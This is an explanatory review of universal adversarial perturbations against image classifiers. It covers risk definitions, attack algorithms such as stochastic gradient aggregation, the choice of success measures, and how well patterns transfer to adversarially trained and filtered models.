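# Universal adversarial perturbations against defended models

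## What are universal perturbations and defended models?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. Most attacks on them compute a new change for every photograph. A universal perturbation is a pattern that the attacker computes once and adds, unchanged, to any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for the leading classifiers of the time and can be faint enough for a person to overlook.

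Those classifiers were undefended, meaning that their developers had trained them in the ordinary way, without considering attackers. A defended model has been trained to resist attacks or sits behind a filter, a denoiser or a detector. A pattern that works on an undefended model doesn't necessarily work on a defended one.

### One pattern for many images

The first figure in the 2017 paper shows the effect of adding one pattern to nine photographs. The network's original labels include joystick, balloon and flagpole, but once the pattern is added, most of the labels are dog breeds, such as Labrador and Chihuahua. It is typical for the wrong labels to be concentrated in a few classes. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced how GoogLeNet relabeled each class of image, they found that most of the errors were assigned to a handful of "dominant" labels.

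Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to image x, and v for the pattern. The pattern counts as universal, for a budget ε and a tolerated failure rate δ, if it meets two conditions:

$$\max_i |v_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here D is the distribution of natural images and i indexes the numbers that make up an image. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three such numbers, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 10 means that each number can change by at most 10 in either direction, about 4% of the scale. Many papers rescale images to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 10/255, which Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) describe as a popular choice in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*. The limit applies to each number separately, so the pattern can use the full budget at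 every pixel. A typical input has some 150,000 numbers, so many small changes can add up to a large effect on the output.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the 2017 patterns from 10,000 training images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested them on 50,000 other images. At ε = 10, the pattern changed the label of 93.3% of the test images on a network called CaffeNet. The lowest figure among the six networks was 77.8%, on VGG-19. They also compared a universal pattern with random noise on CaffeNet, this time fixing the perturbation's overall (Euclidean) length instead of its largest entry. The universal pattern changed 85% of labels, while random noise of equal length changed only 10%.

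Universality matters in practice because an image-specific attack requires seeing the image beforehand and computing a new perturbation for it, while a universal perturbation can be applied to images the attacker has never seen. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) gives the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which in effect adds the same pattern to every picture the camera takes.

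### Expected, universal and adversarial risk

The convenience has a price, since one pattern for all images cannot do more harm than the best pattern for each. Mummadi and colleagues make this exact with three kinds of risk. Let θ stand for the parameters of the network, y for the true label of x, L for the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse) and S for the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for instance all those within the budget ε. Then:

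$$\rho_{exp}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

$$\rho_{uni}(\theta,S)=\sup_{v\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x+v,y)\big]$$

$$\rho_{adv}(\theta,S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{v\in S} L(\theta,x+v,y)\Big]$$

Expected risk is the average loss on clean images. Universal risk is the highest average loss that any single pattern in S can cause. Adversarial risk is the average loss when the attacker picks the worst pattern in S for each image. The formulas for universal and adversarial risk differ only in the order of the average and "sup", which means the least upper bound and can be read here as the maximum.

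If S contains the zero perturbation, that is, if the attacker is free to do nothing, then

$$\rho_{exp}(\theta)\le\rho_{uni}(\theta,S)\le\rho_{adv}(\theta,S).$$

The proof takes two steps.

1. Put v = 0 into the definition of universal risk. The average loss is then exactly the expected risk. The supremum over all of S cannot be smaller than the value at one of its members, so universal risk is at least expected risk.
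2. Fix any v in S. For every single image, the loss under v is no greater than the loss under the worst perturbation for that image. Averaging over images preserves the inequality, so the average loss under v is at most the adversarial risk. This holds for every v in S, hence also for the supremum.

Only the first step requires the set of allowed perturbations to include the zero perturbation. Without it, every perturbation in the set might make the images easier to classify, and universal risk could fall below expected risk.

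Expected, adversarial and universal risk can differ widely. Suppose a network labels two images correctly, and an attacker has two patterns, a and b. Pattern a causes an error only on the first image, and pattern b only on the second. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, expected risk is 0. Adversarial risk is 1, because each image has a pattern that causes an error. Universal risk is one half, because the attacker must use the same pattern on both images.

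So a network with low adversarial risk also has low universal risk, for the same loss and the same S, but the reverse need not hold. Both risks are defined by the worst perturbation that exists, while an experiment only measures the worst one found. Any pattern tested therefore gives a lower bound on universal risk. A weak image-specific attack can easily do less damage than a strong universal pattern without contradicting the inequality.

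### Source, target and the four cases

The risks describe one network at a time, but many experiments involve two. The attacker computes the pattern on a source model and uses it on a target model. The attack is white-box when the attacker has full access to the target and computes the pattern directly on it. If the source and target differ and the pattern still succeeds, it has transferred. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) describes transferability as the ability of examples made for one model to mislead others with different architectures and training data.

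Transfer matters because attackers often lack access to the target model's internals. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, call an attack black-box if the attacker knows neither the target's parameters nor its architecture. Such an attacker can send the target many queries and learn from its outputs, or compute a pattern on another network and hope that it also fools the target.

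Since either network may be defended or not, there are four cases.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended source** | The ordinary setting, and the baseline for everything else | The attacker prepares on an ordinary network and meets a hardened one |
| **Defended source** | The attacker prepares on a hardened network and meets an ordinary one | The attacker prepares on a hardened network and meets the same one (white-box) or another (transfer) |

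Filters make this scheme slightly less clear, because an attacker may have an exact copy of the classifier but know nothing about the filter in front of it. The source model is then undefended and the target model is defended, even though both use the same network.

### Families of defence

*Adversarial training* changes the network itself. Throughout training, the developer computes perturbed inputs against the network in its current state and trains it to label them correctly. In a 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues called it the only defence they knew of that strong white-box attacks had not broken. *Ensemble adversarial training* also uses perturbed inputs, but the developer computes them in advance on other, fixed networks. "Ensemble" refers to those other networks, and the finished model is a single network.

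The remaining families leave the classifier unchanged. *Input filters* alter each image before classification to try to break up the pattern, for example by JPEG compression or by random resizing and padding. *Denoisers* are networks trained to restore the clean image. *Detectors* look for signs of a perturbation and flag or reject the input. Mummadi and colleagues object that detectors and rectifying networks make the model larger and slower to run and, more seriously, that their designers assume the attacker does not know about them.

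Developers also combine these ideas, and the defences in use change over time. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, tests against five defences: an adversarially trained network, three methods that clean the input (HGD, NRP and DiffPure), and RS. In *Regional Homogeneity* (2019), Li, Bai and colleagues reproduced nine defences and measured each one's error rate on 5,000 clean ImageNet images.

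| Defence | Family | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| High-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) | denoiser | 18.6% |
| Random resizing and padding (R&P) | input filter | 19.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble version | ensemble adversarial training | 21.3% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble version with four networks | ensemble adversarial training | 24.5% |
| Inception-v3, ensemble version with three networks | ensemble adversarial training | 25.0% |
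| Feature denoising (FD) | adversarial training | 35.1% |
| Total variance minimisation (TVM) | input filter | 37.4% |
| Projected gradient descent training (PGD) | adversarial training | 40.9% |
| Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) | adversarial training | 48.6% |

The underlying networks differ, so the last column does not isolate how much each defence reduces accuracy. It does show that some defended models misclassify nearly half of all images before any attack, which makes the effect of attacks harder to measure.

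### Measuring success

Three measures are common. The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the pattern, regardless of the true label. Error increase, which Li and colleagues use, is the error rate on perturbed images minus the error rate on clean ones, in percentage points. Accuracy under attack is the share of perturbed images that the target still labels correctly.

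The three can give quite different impressions of a single experiment. Take ten images, of which the network gets seven right before the attack:

| Images | Before the attack | With the pattern | Label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | right | right | no |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | right | wrong | yes |
| 8 | wrong | right | yes |
| 9, 10 | wrong | wrong, with another label | yes |

Seven labels change, so the fooling ratio is 70%. The error rate rises from 30% to 60%, an increase of 30 points. Accuracy under attack is 40%. An author could truthfully report any of these numbers, and a reader who compared the 70% in one paper with the 30 points in another would think the same attack was much stronger in the first.

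The gap follows a simple rule. Let a be the share of images that go from right to wrong, b the share that go from wrong to right, and c the share that go from one wrong label to another. Then

$$\text{fooling ratio}=a+b+c,\qquad \text{error increase}=a-b.$$

The fooling ratio is therefore never smaller than the error increase, and the gap between them is 2b + c. Both b and c count only images that the network got wrong before the perturbation, so the gap is at most twice the clean error rate. For a model with 5% clean error, that is at most 10 points, which hardly matters. For the logit-pairing model in the table above, which has 48.6% clean error, the limit is 97.2 points, so the gap could be almost any size.

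Clean error also affects comparisons based on error increase. If error rose by 10 points for both models, the HGD denoiser would have 71.4% accuracy and the logit-pairing model 41.4%. They would rank as equally robust by this measure, despite a 30-point difference in accuracy that would matter to anyone choosing a classifier.

Papers also use two other measures. The 2026 benchmark reports an "attack success rate" that compares predictions with the true labels, so it is closer to accuracy under attack than to the fooling ratio, despite the similar name. Mummadi and colleagues fix an error rate and look for the smallest ε at which an attack reaches it.

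### Transfer between undefended networks

A weak result against a defended model means little unless we know how well patterns transfer to undefended models. The table gives fooling ratios at ε = 10 for patterns computed on ResNet152, a deep convolutional network, in tests from three years. The 2023 figures come from *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which used a stochastic gradient method. The 2025 figures come from *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025), whose method needs no photographs. It starts from noise and uses enlarged crops of the developing pattern in place of images.

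| Target | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017 | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Lee and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 (the source itself) | 84.0% | 93.16% | 85.65% |
| VGG16 | 47.0% | 80.98% | 88.59% |
| VGG19 | 45.5% | 78.29% | 87.35% |
| GoogLeNet | 50.5% | 61.61% | 76.00% |
| AlexNet (2017: the similar CaffeNet) | 46.3% | 50.12% | 58.82% |

A good pattern made on one ordinary convolutional network now changes between about half and nine tenths of the labels on another that its maker never used. The 2025 pattern did slightly better on VGG16 than on its own source network. The figures in that column are averages of five runs, with standard deviations between about 0.9 and 1.7 points, so random variation between runs does not account for the improvement on VGG16 or AlexNet.

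Results from different papers are only roughly comparable. When Liu and colleagues ran the 2017 algorithm, also from ResNet152 at ε = 10, they measured 64.00% on VGG16, whereas the original paper reported 47.0%. Some of the apparent progress between the first two columns must therefore come from differences in set-up.

Transfer also varies with the pair of models and the direction. In the 2023 test, a pattern computed on AlexNet reached a fooling ratio of 35.29% on ResNet152, while one computed on ResNet152 reached 50.12% on AlexNet. A pattern from VGG16 reached 93.08% on the closely related VGG19. These high figures are for convolutional networks. In their supplement, Lee and colleagues also tested DeiT3, a transformer, a different type of architecture. A pattern from ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, changed 86.57% of labels on ConvNeXt-B and 13.94% on DeiT3. A pattern computed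 on DeiT3 itself changed only 9.54% of labels there. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the method being designed for convolutional networks. DeiT3 had no defence, so a low fooling ratio does not by itself show that a model is defended.

Finally, the fooling ratio depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues computed patterns on ResNet50 and tested them on Inception-v3 at three budgets. The fooling ratio was 28.98% at ε = 8, 42.32% at ε = 10 and 74.21% at ε = 16. Tests against defences often use budgets of 16 or more. Li and colleagues used 16 and 32, and the 2026 benchmark uses 16. Results from these tests need to be compared with an undefended baseline at the same budget, which will be much higher than the one in the table.

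## How are universal perturbations computed, and what does batch randomness do?

The first algorithm for universal perturbations processed training images one at a time. Most later attacks use the gradient of the loss over random batches of images, which is faster and usually produces a stronger perturbation. Both methods are partly random, because the perturbation depends on which images the attacker draws and in what order.

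### Accumulating a pattern image by image

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with v = 0 and visits the training images in turn. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra perturbation r that pushes x + v across the network's decision boundary, adds r to the pattern and trims the result to the budget:

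$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(v+r)$$

Clipping sets every entry above ε to ε and every entry below −ε to −ε. After each full pass, the algorithm measures the fooling ratio on the training images and stops if the ratio has reached the chosen level.

To find r, the algorithm uses DeepFool, an image-specific attack that treats the network as roughly linear near the current point. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, write out the calculation. Let s_k be the network's score for class k at x + v, and let c be the image's current label. For every other class k, the attack computes the difference between the two gradients, w_k = ∇s_k − ∇s_c. The estimated distance to the boundary between c and k is then |s_k − s_c| / ‖w_k‖. The attack picks the class ℓ with the nearest boundary and steps straight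 towards it:

$$r=\frac{|s_\ell-s_c|}{\lVert w_\ell\rVert^2}\,w_\ell$$

Each r depends on the pattern so far, and so on all the earlier images. A step that fools the model on the current image can also undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that the outer loop isn't guaranteed to converge and that the method is slow because it runs a separate attack on every image.

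### Stochastic gradient ascent

Shafahi and colleagues instead maximise the average loss over the training images directly. This is the quantity inside the definition of universal risk, with a sample of images standing in for the whole distribution. Each update draws a random batch B, averages the gradients, takes the sign of each entry, moves by a step size α and clips:

$$g=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\nabla_v L(\theta,x+v,y),\qquad v\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(v+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

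The sign step keeps only the sign of each entry in g, so each update changes every entry of the pattern by the same amount. With α = 1 and ε = 10, an entry can go from zero to its limit in ten updates.

The gradient method was much faster than the older method and reduced accuracy further. Shafahi and colleagues ran both for ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet images. On Inception-v1, which labels 69.7% of clean validation images correctly, the older method reduced accuracy to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds, while the gradient method reduced it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. On VGG16, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 36.0% with the older method and to 22.5% with the gradient method, which took less than a sixth of the time.

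The sign step is convenient but not essential. Shafahi and colleagues compared four update rules on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Plain gradient steps left the network with 42.56% accuracy under attack. Sign steps left 13.79%, and Adam, which rescales each entry by its recent gradients, left 13.30%. Momentum, which adds part of the previous update to the current one, left 13.08% without taking signs.

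### Why the loss has a cap

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It has no upper limit, so an attacker who maximises its average over many images can raise that average a lot by pushing p close to zero on a single image.

Suppose pattern A raises the loss to 100 on one of ten images and leaves the other nine at 0, while pattern B raises it to 8 on all ten. An attacker maximizing the average loss would choose A, which averages 10, over B, which averages 8. But B causes ten errors and A only one, because a loss of 8 means the correct label has a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and the top label among 1,000 classes must have at least 1 in 1,000.

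Shafahi and colleagues cap L at a value β. With β = 9, the averages in the example become 0.9 and 8, and the attacker chooses B. An image whose loss has passed 9 also stops contributing to the gradient, so the images that the pattern has not yet fooled determine the direction of the next step. In a test on Inception-v3, repeated with five random subsets of the training data, the attack did more damage with this cap than without one. Liu and colleagues later used β = 9 as well.

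### How signs turn noise into lost progress

A random batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training images. The errors average out over many batches, but only if the attacker adds up the gradients themselves. Adding up their signs can give a different answer. Liu and colleagues show this with a four-entry pattern, where the gradients from two successive batches differ in sign at two entries. The last two rows show the result of adding the gradients before taking signs.

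| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from one batch | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Gradient from the next batch | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Signs, one batch | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signs, next batch | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum of the signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Sign of that sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The largest entries in the two gradients are 1.00 and 0.70, but the pattern ends up unchanged at both positions. In each case, the other batch has a gradient of −0.01, which cancels the step because rounding gives both gradients equal weight. Entries 2 and 3, where the loss is less sensitive, move twice.

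If the gradients stay fixed over such short steps, the combined loss on the two batches rises by the sum, over all entries, of each entry's movement times its summed gradient. Two separate sign steps raise the loss by α(2 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.35) = 0.94α. A single step on the summed gradient raises it by α(0.99 + 0.12 + 0.35 + 0.69) = 2.15α, more than twice as much with half as many updates. Liu and colleagues call this cancellation "gradient vanishing", a term more commonly used for a different problem, in which gradients shrink as they pass back through the many layers of a deep network.

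### Small batches or large ones

A larger batch makes the gradient steadier by averaging over more images. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between successive gradients and found that it was much smaller with large batches. Large batches also need fewer updates per pass through the data, and so fewer roundings. The average fooling ratio rose with batch size at first, but fell when the batches became very large.

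They explain the fall with an idea from research on training networks. Noise from small batches tends to push the search away from narrow peaks of the loss and towards broad ones. A pattern on a narrow peak works well for the images and network the attacker used, but loses its effect if either changes, because the peak shifts. A pattern on a broad peak loses less of its effect. On this account, small batches waste progress through rounding, while very large ones settle on patterns that don't generalise.

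The rise and fall of the fooling ratio fit this account but don't establish it, because batch size also sets the number of updates. With 10,000 images and 20 passes, an attacker makes 20,000 updates with batches of 10, 800 with batches of 250 and 80 with batches of 2,500. Some of the drop at the largest batch sizes could come from stopping too soon. Comparing batch sizes at an equal number of updates would separate the two explanations.

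The same trade-off between noise and specialisation appears in an attack that doesn't use gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) describes an evolutionary method, which keeps a population of candidate patterns and breeds from the most successful. The paper reports that using a new batch of 64 images in every generation made the feedback too noisy, since the best candidate on one batch might fail on the next. Keeping one batch throughout would have produced a pattern specialised to those 64 images, so the method changes the batch every four generations.

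### Stochastic gradient aggregation

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose stochastic gradient aggregation, which keeps the small batches but delays the rounding that matters most. It works as follows with VGG16 as the source model.

1. Draw a large batch of 250 images. Make a temporary copy u of the current pattern v, and set a running total of gradients to zero.
2. Draw 10 of the 250 images at random and compute their average gradient at u.
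3. Add this gradient, unrounded, to the running total. Then move u by an ordinary sign step and clip it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 100 small batches.
5. Discard u. Update v once, using the sign of the running total, and clip it.

Because the temporary copy u moves, the total collects gradients from a range of nearby patterns, and v moves in a direction that helps over that whole range. If u stayed at v throughout, the total would approximate the ordinary gradient of the large batch, and the method would gain little over a plain large-batch attack. Rounding to signs still affects the path of u, but v takes one rounded step instead of 100.

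The table gives the average fooling ratio on five undefended networks at ε = 10, with stochastic gradient ascent as the baseline. The last column gives the improvement when Liu and colleagues switched both methods to a loss based on the network's raw scores (logits).

| Source | Baseline | With aggregation | Gain | Gain with the logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.38% | 61.71% | 5.33 | 5.25 |
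| GoogLeNet | 68.56% | 73.57% | 5.01 | 3.83 |
| VGG16 | 62.05% | 68.17% | 6.12 | 3.02 |
| VGG19 | 62.06% | 66.86% | 4.80 | 2.84 |
| ResNet152 | 68.07% | 72.83% | 4.76 | 3.02 |

Aggregation helped in all ten comparisons. The largest gain was 6.12 points, on VGG16. About half of that gain disappears with the logit loss, mainly because the baseline improves to 64.49%. Adding momentum also raises the baseline, to 65.10%, so both of these simpler changes provide part of the improvement that aggregation does.

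These averages include the source network itself. When it is excluded, the VGG16 pattern's average still rises from 54.2% to 60.7%, so the gain extends to other networks. With GoogLeNet as the source, all of the improvement comes from transfer to other networks, because the fooling ratio on GoogLeNet itself fell slightly, from 90.70% to 90.64%.

Aggregation also takes more computation. Each update of the VGG16 pattern uses 1,000 image gradients instead of 250, and Liu and colleagues report in their supplement that the running time rose from about 25 minutes to 73. The attacker computes each pattern only once, so for most purposes the extra time hardly matters. To check that the extra gradients alone did not explain the gain, Liu and colleagues ran a version that performs the same inner steps but keeps u as the new pattern instead of aggregating the gradients, and it did clearly worse.

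### Attacks with few images

The gains look larger when the attacker has only 500 images, with the average fooling ratio rising from 62.98% to 78.60%. But Liu and colleagues appear to have tested each of these patterns on the network used to compute it, so the figures measure success on new images, not transfer to new networks.

| Network | Baseline | With aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.35% | 94.03% |
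| GoogLeNet | 41.68% | 68.33% |
| VGG16 | 81.70% | 89.83% |
| VGG19 | 75.74% | 88.70% |
| ResNet152 | 23.44% | 52.12% |

GoogLeNet and ResNet152 account for about 70% of the total improvement. Both have very low baselines, and scarce data may not be the only reason. If Liu and colleagues kept their usual 20 passes and batches of 250, the baseline had only 40 updates, compared with 800 for 10,000 images. Shafahi and colleagues allowed for this in their own study of data size by using 100 passes for 500 images and only 10 for the largest sets. They still found that the attack on Inception-v3 became much stronger once the images outnumbered the 1,000 classes.

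Weng and colleagues found that the amount of data made almost no difference in their tests on ResNet-50. They obtained high fooling ratios from as few as 100 images, both with patterns optimised directly and with patterns from a generator network. Photographs from Microsoft COCO worked about as well as those from ImageNet. These results are hard to reconcile with the collapse on ResNet152 unless the training procedure matters a good deal. They show that 500 images can be enough for an effective attack, and that the 78.60% should be compared with a baseline that has had enough updates.

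### Varying the source network too

Gradient aggregation varies the images and the nearby patterns, but the source network stays the same. A dynamic maximin attack varies the network as well. For each batch, the attacker first adjusts the source model's weights slightly to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and then updates the pattern to raise the loss on the adjusted network. In simplified form, the objective is

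$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{\theta'\ \text{near}\ \theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta',x+v,y)\big].$$

A pattern that scores well here has to work on the least favourable network among those with weights close to the original's, so it should depend less on the exact weights of one model. This could plausibly improve transfer between ordinary networks. It is less clear why it would help against adversarially trained ones, since slightly changing an ordinary network's weights does not amount to adversarial training.

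### Three sources of variation

Two runs of the same attack can differ in the sampled images, their order and batching, and the starting pattern. Papers often group these under "random seed", although they can have quite different effects.

The choice of images matters most when there are few of them. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), Park, Wei and colleagues varied the number of images that a pattern had to work on, from 1 to 256. For each number, they added patterns aimed at particular classes to training images, relabelled the images with those classes, and trained a new network on the result. Only the pattern connected an image with its new label, so the network's accuracy on ordinary test images measured how much the patterns had in common with real features of the classes. Accuracy was 74.5% for patterns made for a single image, 57.4% for 8 images, 34.3%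 for 16 and 19.1% for 256, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Most of the change happens below 32 images. A tiny sample therefore produces a different kind of pattern, closer to an image-specific one, while two samples of several thousand images should give patterns of the same kind.

Changing only the order of the training images changes the pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the same images five times and obtained five different patterns for GoogLeNet. The normalised inner product of two patterns is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, and no pair exceeded 0.1. The five patterns still look similar in texture, possibly because a texture can shift sideways and keep its effect even though the pixels no longer match. Park and colleagues found that universal patterns keep some of their success after such shifts, whereas image-specific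 perturbations drop to chance once they move by more than eight pixels.

Shafahi and colleagues note that changing the batch size also sometimes makes patterns for the same network look slightly different. We can't infer much about strength from either observation, since very different patterns can fool equally many images.

The starting pattern is often fixed. The 2017 algorithm and gradient aggregation both start at zero, so all their variation comes from the images and batches. Random starts are common in image-specific attacks, but there is little evidence on how they affect universal ones when everything else is held constant.

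### How much success varies between runs

Lee and colleagues use no photographs, so the randomness in their attack comes from noise. In the supplement, they compute patterns on four networks and test them on five others, all undefended. The standard deviation of the fooling ratio for their method ranges from 0.26 to 2.04 points. With DenseNet121 as the source, the fooling ratio was 43.72% ± 0.26 on ResNet152 and 72.82% ± 2.04 on GoogLeNet, so the spread on one target can be about eight times that on another even when the source is the same.

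Uncertainty from the test images is much smaller. On 50,000 images, a fooling ratio of 50% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A large test set makes the score of one pattern precise but doesn't show how well the pattern from another run of the attack would score.

Variation is also small on other tasks. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes a universal attack on SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images and video. On three video datasets, the attack's success varied only slightly across five seeds, which controlled the selection of training and test images.

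The spread between runs can be much larger when something alters the image after the attacker adds the pattern. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports success over ten runs of each of four methods, under random changes such as rotation, shifting, scaling and brightness. For a standard universal attack, the standard deviation was 1.1 points under rotation alone, but 11.4 under small shifts and 10.1 under a combination of scaling, rotation and brightness changes. For a method designed to survive such changes, it stayed between 1.5 and 3.1 points. With a deviation of 11 points, comparing single runs could easily rank two attacks in the wrong order.

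Liu and colleagues don't report the spread of results for their main comparisons. If the results varied between patterns as much as those of Lee and colleagues, with a standard deviation of, say, 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A gain of 5 or 6 points would then be unlikely to be due to chance, especially since the ten comparisons consistently favor the same method. A single gain of 3 points would be much weaker evidence of a real improvement.

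### Does batch randomness matter against defended models?

No published experiment appears to directly measure how batch randomness affects universal attacks on defended models. Such an experiment would have to vary the attack's batch size or seed, hold everything else fixed and measure the result on a defended model. Liu and colleagues tested only undefended networks, including in their supplement. Shafahi and colleagues attacked defended networks with batches of 128, but reported only one accuracy for each network.

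The closest evidence comes from *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021), which covers universal perturbations as well as patches. It reports the mean accuracy of hardened networks on Tiny ImageNet over five runs, and the distribution of accuracy over a grid of attack settings. Networks trained with its defence kept more than 40% accuracy under all three attacks tested, with little variance. This suggests the attacks' weakness against this defence isn't due to an unlucky run. But the figures combine several kinds of variation and don't isolate the effect of batch randomness.

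Results for transfer to hardened networks lack even a basic measure of spread. Lee and colleagues compared their method with TRM-UAP, an earlier data-free attack, using perturbations computed on ResNet152. The average fooling ratio over five undefended networks rose from 65.81% to 79.29%. On two networks hardened by ensemble adversarial training, the success rates rose only from 17.0% to 19.8% and from 11.5% to 13.1%, and the supplement gives no standard deviations for them. If these are single runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, neither gain is distinguishable from chance. If they are averages of five such runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.9 points and the 2.8-point gain looks real. The actual standard deviation on hardened networks might be higher or lower than 1.5 points.

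A change that improves transfer to ordinary networks can also weaken transfer to hardened ones. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports one such case. Its attack trains a generator network that produces a different pattern for each image, so the perturbations are not universal in the sense used here. As training went on, the patterns transferred better to an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 and worse to the adversarially trained version of the same network. An attacker who chose the number of training passes by success on the ordinary version would have ended up with a weaker attack on the hardened one. Batch size might involve a similar trade-off, which tests on undefended networks alone could not reveal.

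## Do perturbations trained on undefended networks fool adversarially trained ones?

Perturbations trained on undefended networks mostly fail to fool adversarially trained ones at the perturbation budgets attackers usually choose. A pattern that changes most labels on an ordinary network may add only a few percentage points to the error rate of an adversarially trained one. The protection is weaker at larger budgets and depends on the kind of adversarial training. Most of the direct evidence comes from a 2019 comparison of then-current defences, and few comparable tests exist for newer networks.

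### The nine-defence comparison

Li and colleagues tested how well an attacker could do against defended models without access to them. They drew 5,000 photographs at random from the ImageNet validation set, computed perturbations on an undefended Inception-v3, and measured how much these increased the error of nine defended models at ε = 16 and ε = 32. Six of the models are adversarially trained, and the other three rely on an input filter or a denoiser.

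Three of these six come from ensemble adversarial training. The remaining three learned from perturbations computed against themselves during training:

- The network labelled PGD (projected gradient descent) is the plain version. At each training step, the developer takes several gradient steps to find a damaging perturbation for every image.
- Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty when the network's raw scores for a clean image and its perturbed copy differ.
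- Feature denoising adds layers that smooth the network's internal signals. A ResNeXt-101 trained this way came first in a 2018 defence competition.

The comparison included two existing universal attacks. One, the 2017 method, builds up a pattern image by image. In the other, a generative attack, the attacker trains a network to turn random noise into a perturbation, then feeds it one fixed input to get a single pattern for all images. Li and colleagues also proposed their own attack, designed with defences in mind, which was stronger than both.

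The table gives each target's clean error rate and the error increase in percentage points.

| Target | Clean error | 2017 method, ε = 16 | 2017 method, ε = 32 | Generative, ε = 16 | Generative, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained with three networks | 25.0% | 1.00 | 7.82 | 5.48 | 33.3 |
| Inception-v3, ensemble-trained with four networks | 24.5% | 1.80 | 8.34 | 4.14 | 29.4 |
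| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble-trained | 21.3% | 1.88 | 5.60 | 3.76 | 22.5 |
| PGD | 40.9% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 10.2 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.6% | 7.98 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 30.0 |
| Feature denoising | 35.1% | −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 11.1 |

At ε = 16, the 2017 method had almost no effect on five of the six networks. The increase of 0.04 points on the PGD network is a net change of two images in 5,000. More than two labels may have changed, because images that go from wrong to right offset new errors. If a tenth of the images had switched between right and wrong, in either direction, the standard error of the increase would be about 0.45 points. The 0.04 and the −0.1 on the feature-denoising network are therefore indistinguishable from no effect.

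The choice of source made little difference at this budget. Li and colleagues repeated the test with the 2017 method on two other undefended sources, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Across all three sources, the increase at ε = 16 was 1.00 to 2.34 points on the ensemble-trained networks and at most 0.40 points on the PGD network. They could not repeat the generative attack because its official code did not support the other two sources.

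The comparison has no undefended target, so it is harder to tell how much of the failure is due to the defences. The nearest substitute is a test by Lee and colleagues, who attacked an undefended Inception-v3 at ε = 16 with perturbations trained on three other networks. Their own method changed 74–77% of labels, and the earlier TRM-UAP attack changed 47–58%. Both attacks are newer than the two in the table, and the measure is different, so these figures only suggest that ε = 16 is ample against an ordinary network of this type.

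The settings may also have weakened the 2017 method at the larger budget. Li and colleagues used each attack's default parameters, and the 2017 algorithm stops once it reaches a chosen fooling ratio on its training images. With a budget of 32, it could reach that ratio early and leave part of the budget unused, which might partly explain the generative attack's large lead at ε = 32.

### Ensemble training and full adversarial training

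The PGD and feature-denoising networks lost much less accuracy than the ensemble-trained ones. Under the generative attack at ε = 32, their error rates rose by 10.2 and 11.1 points, compared with 22.5 to 33.3 points for the ensemble-trained networks. The 2017 method gives the same ordering at both perturbation budgets.

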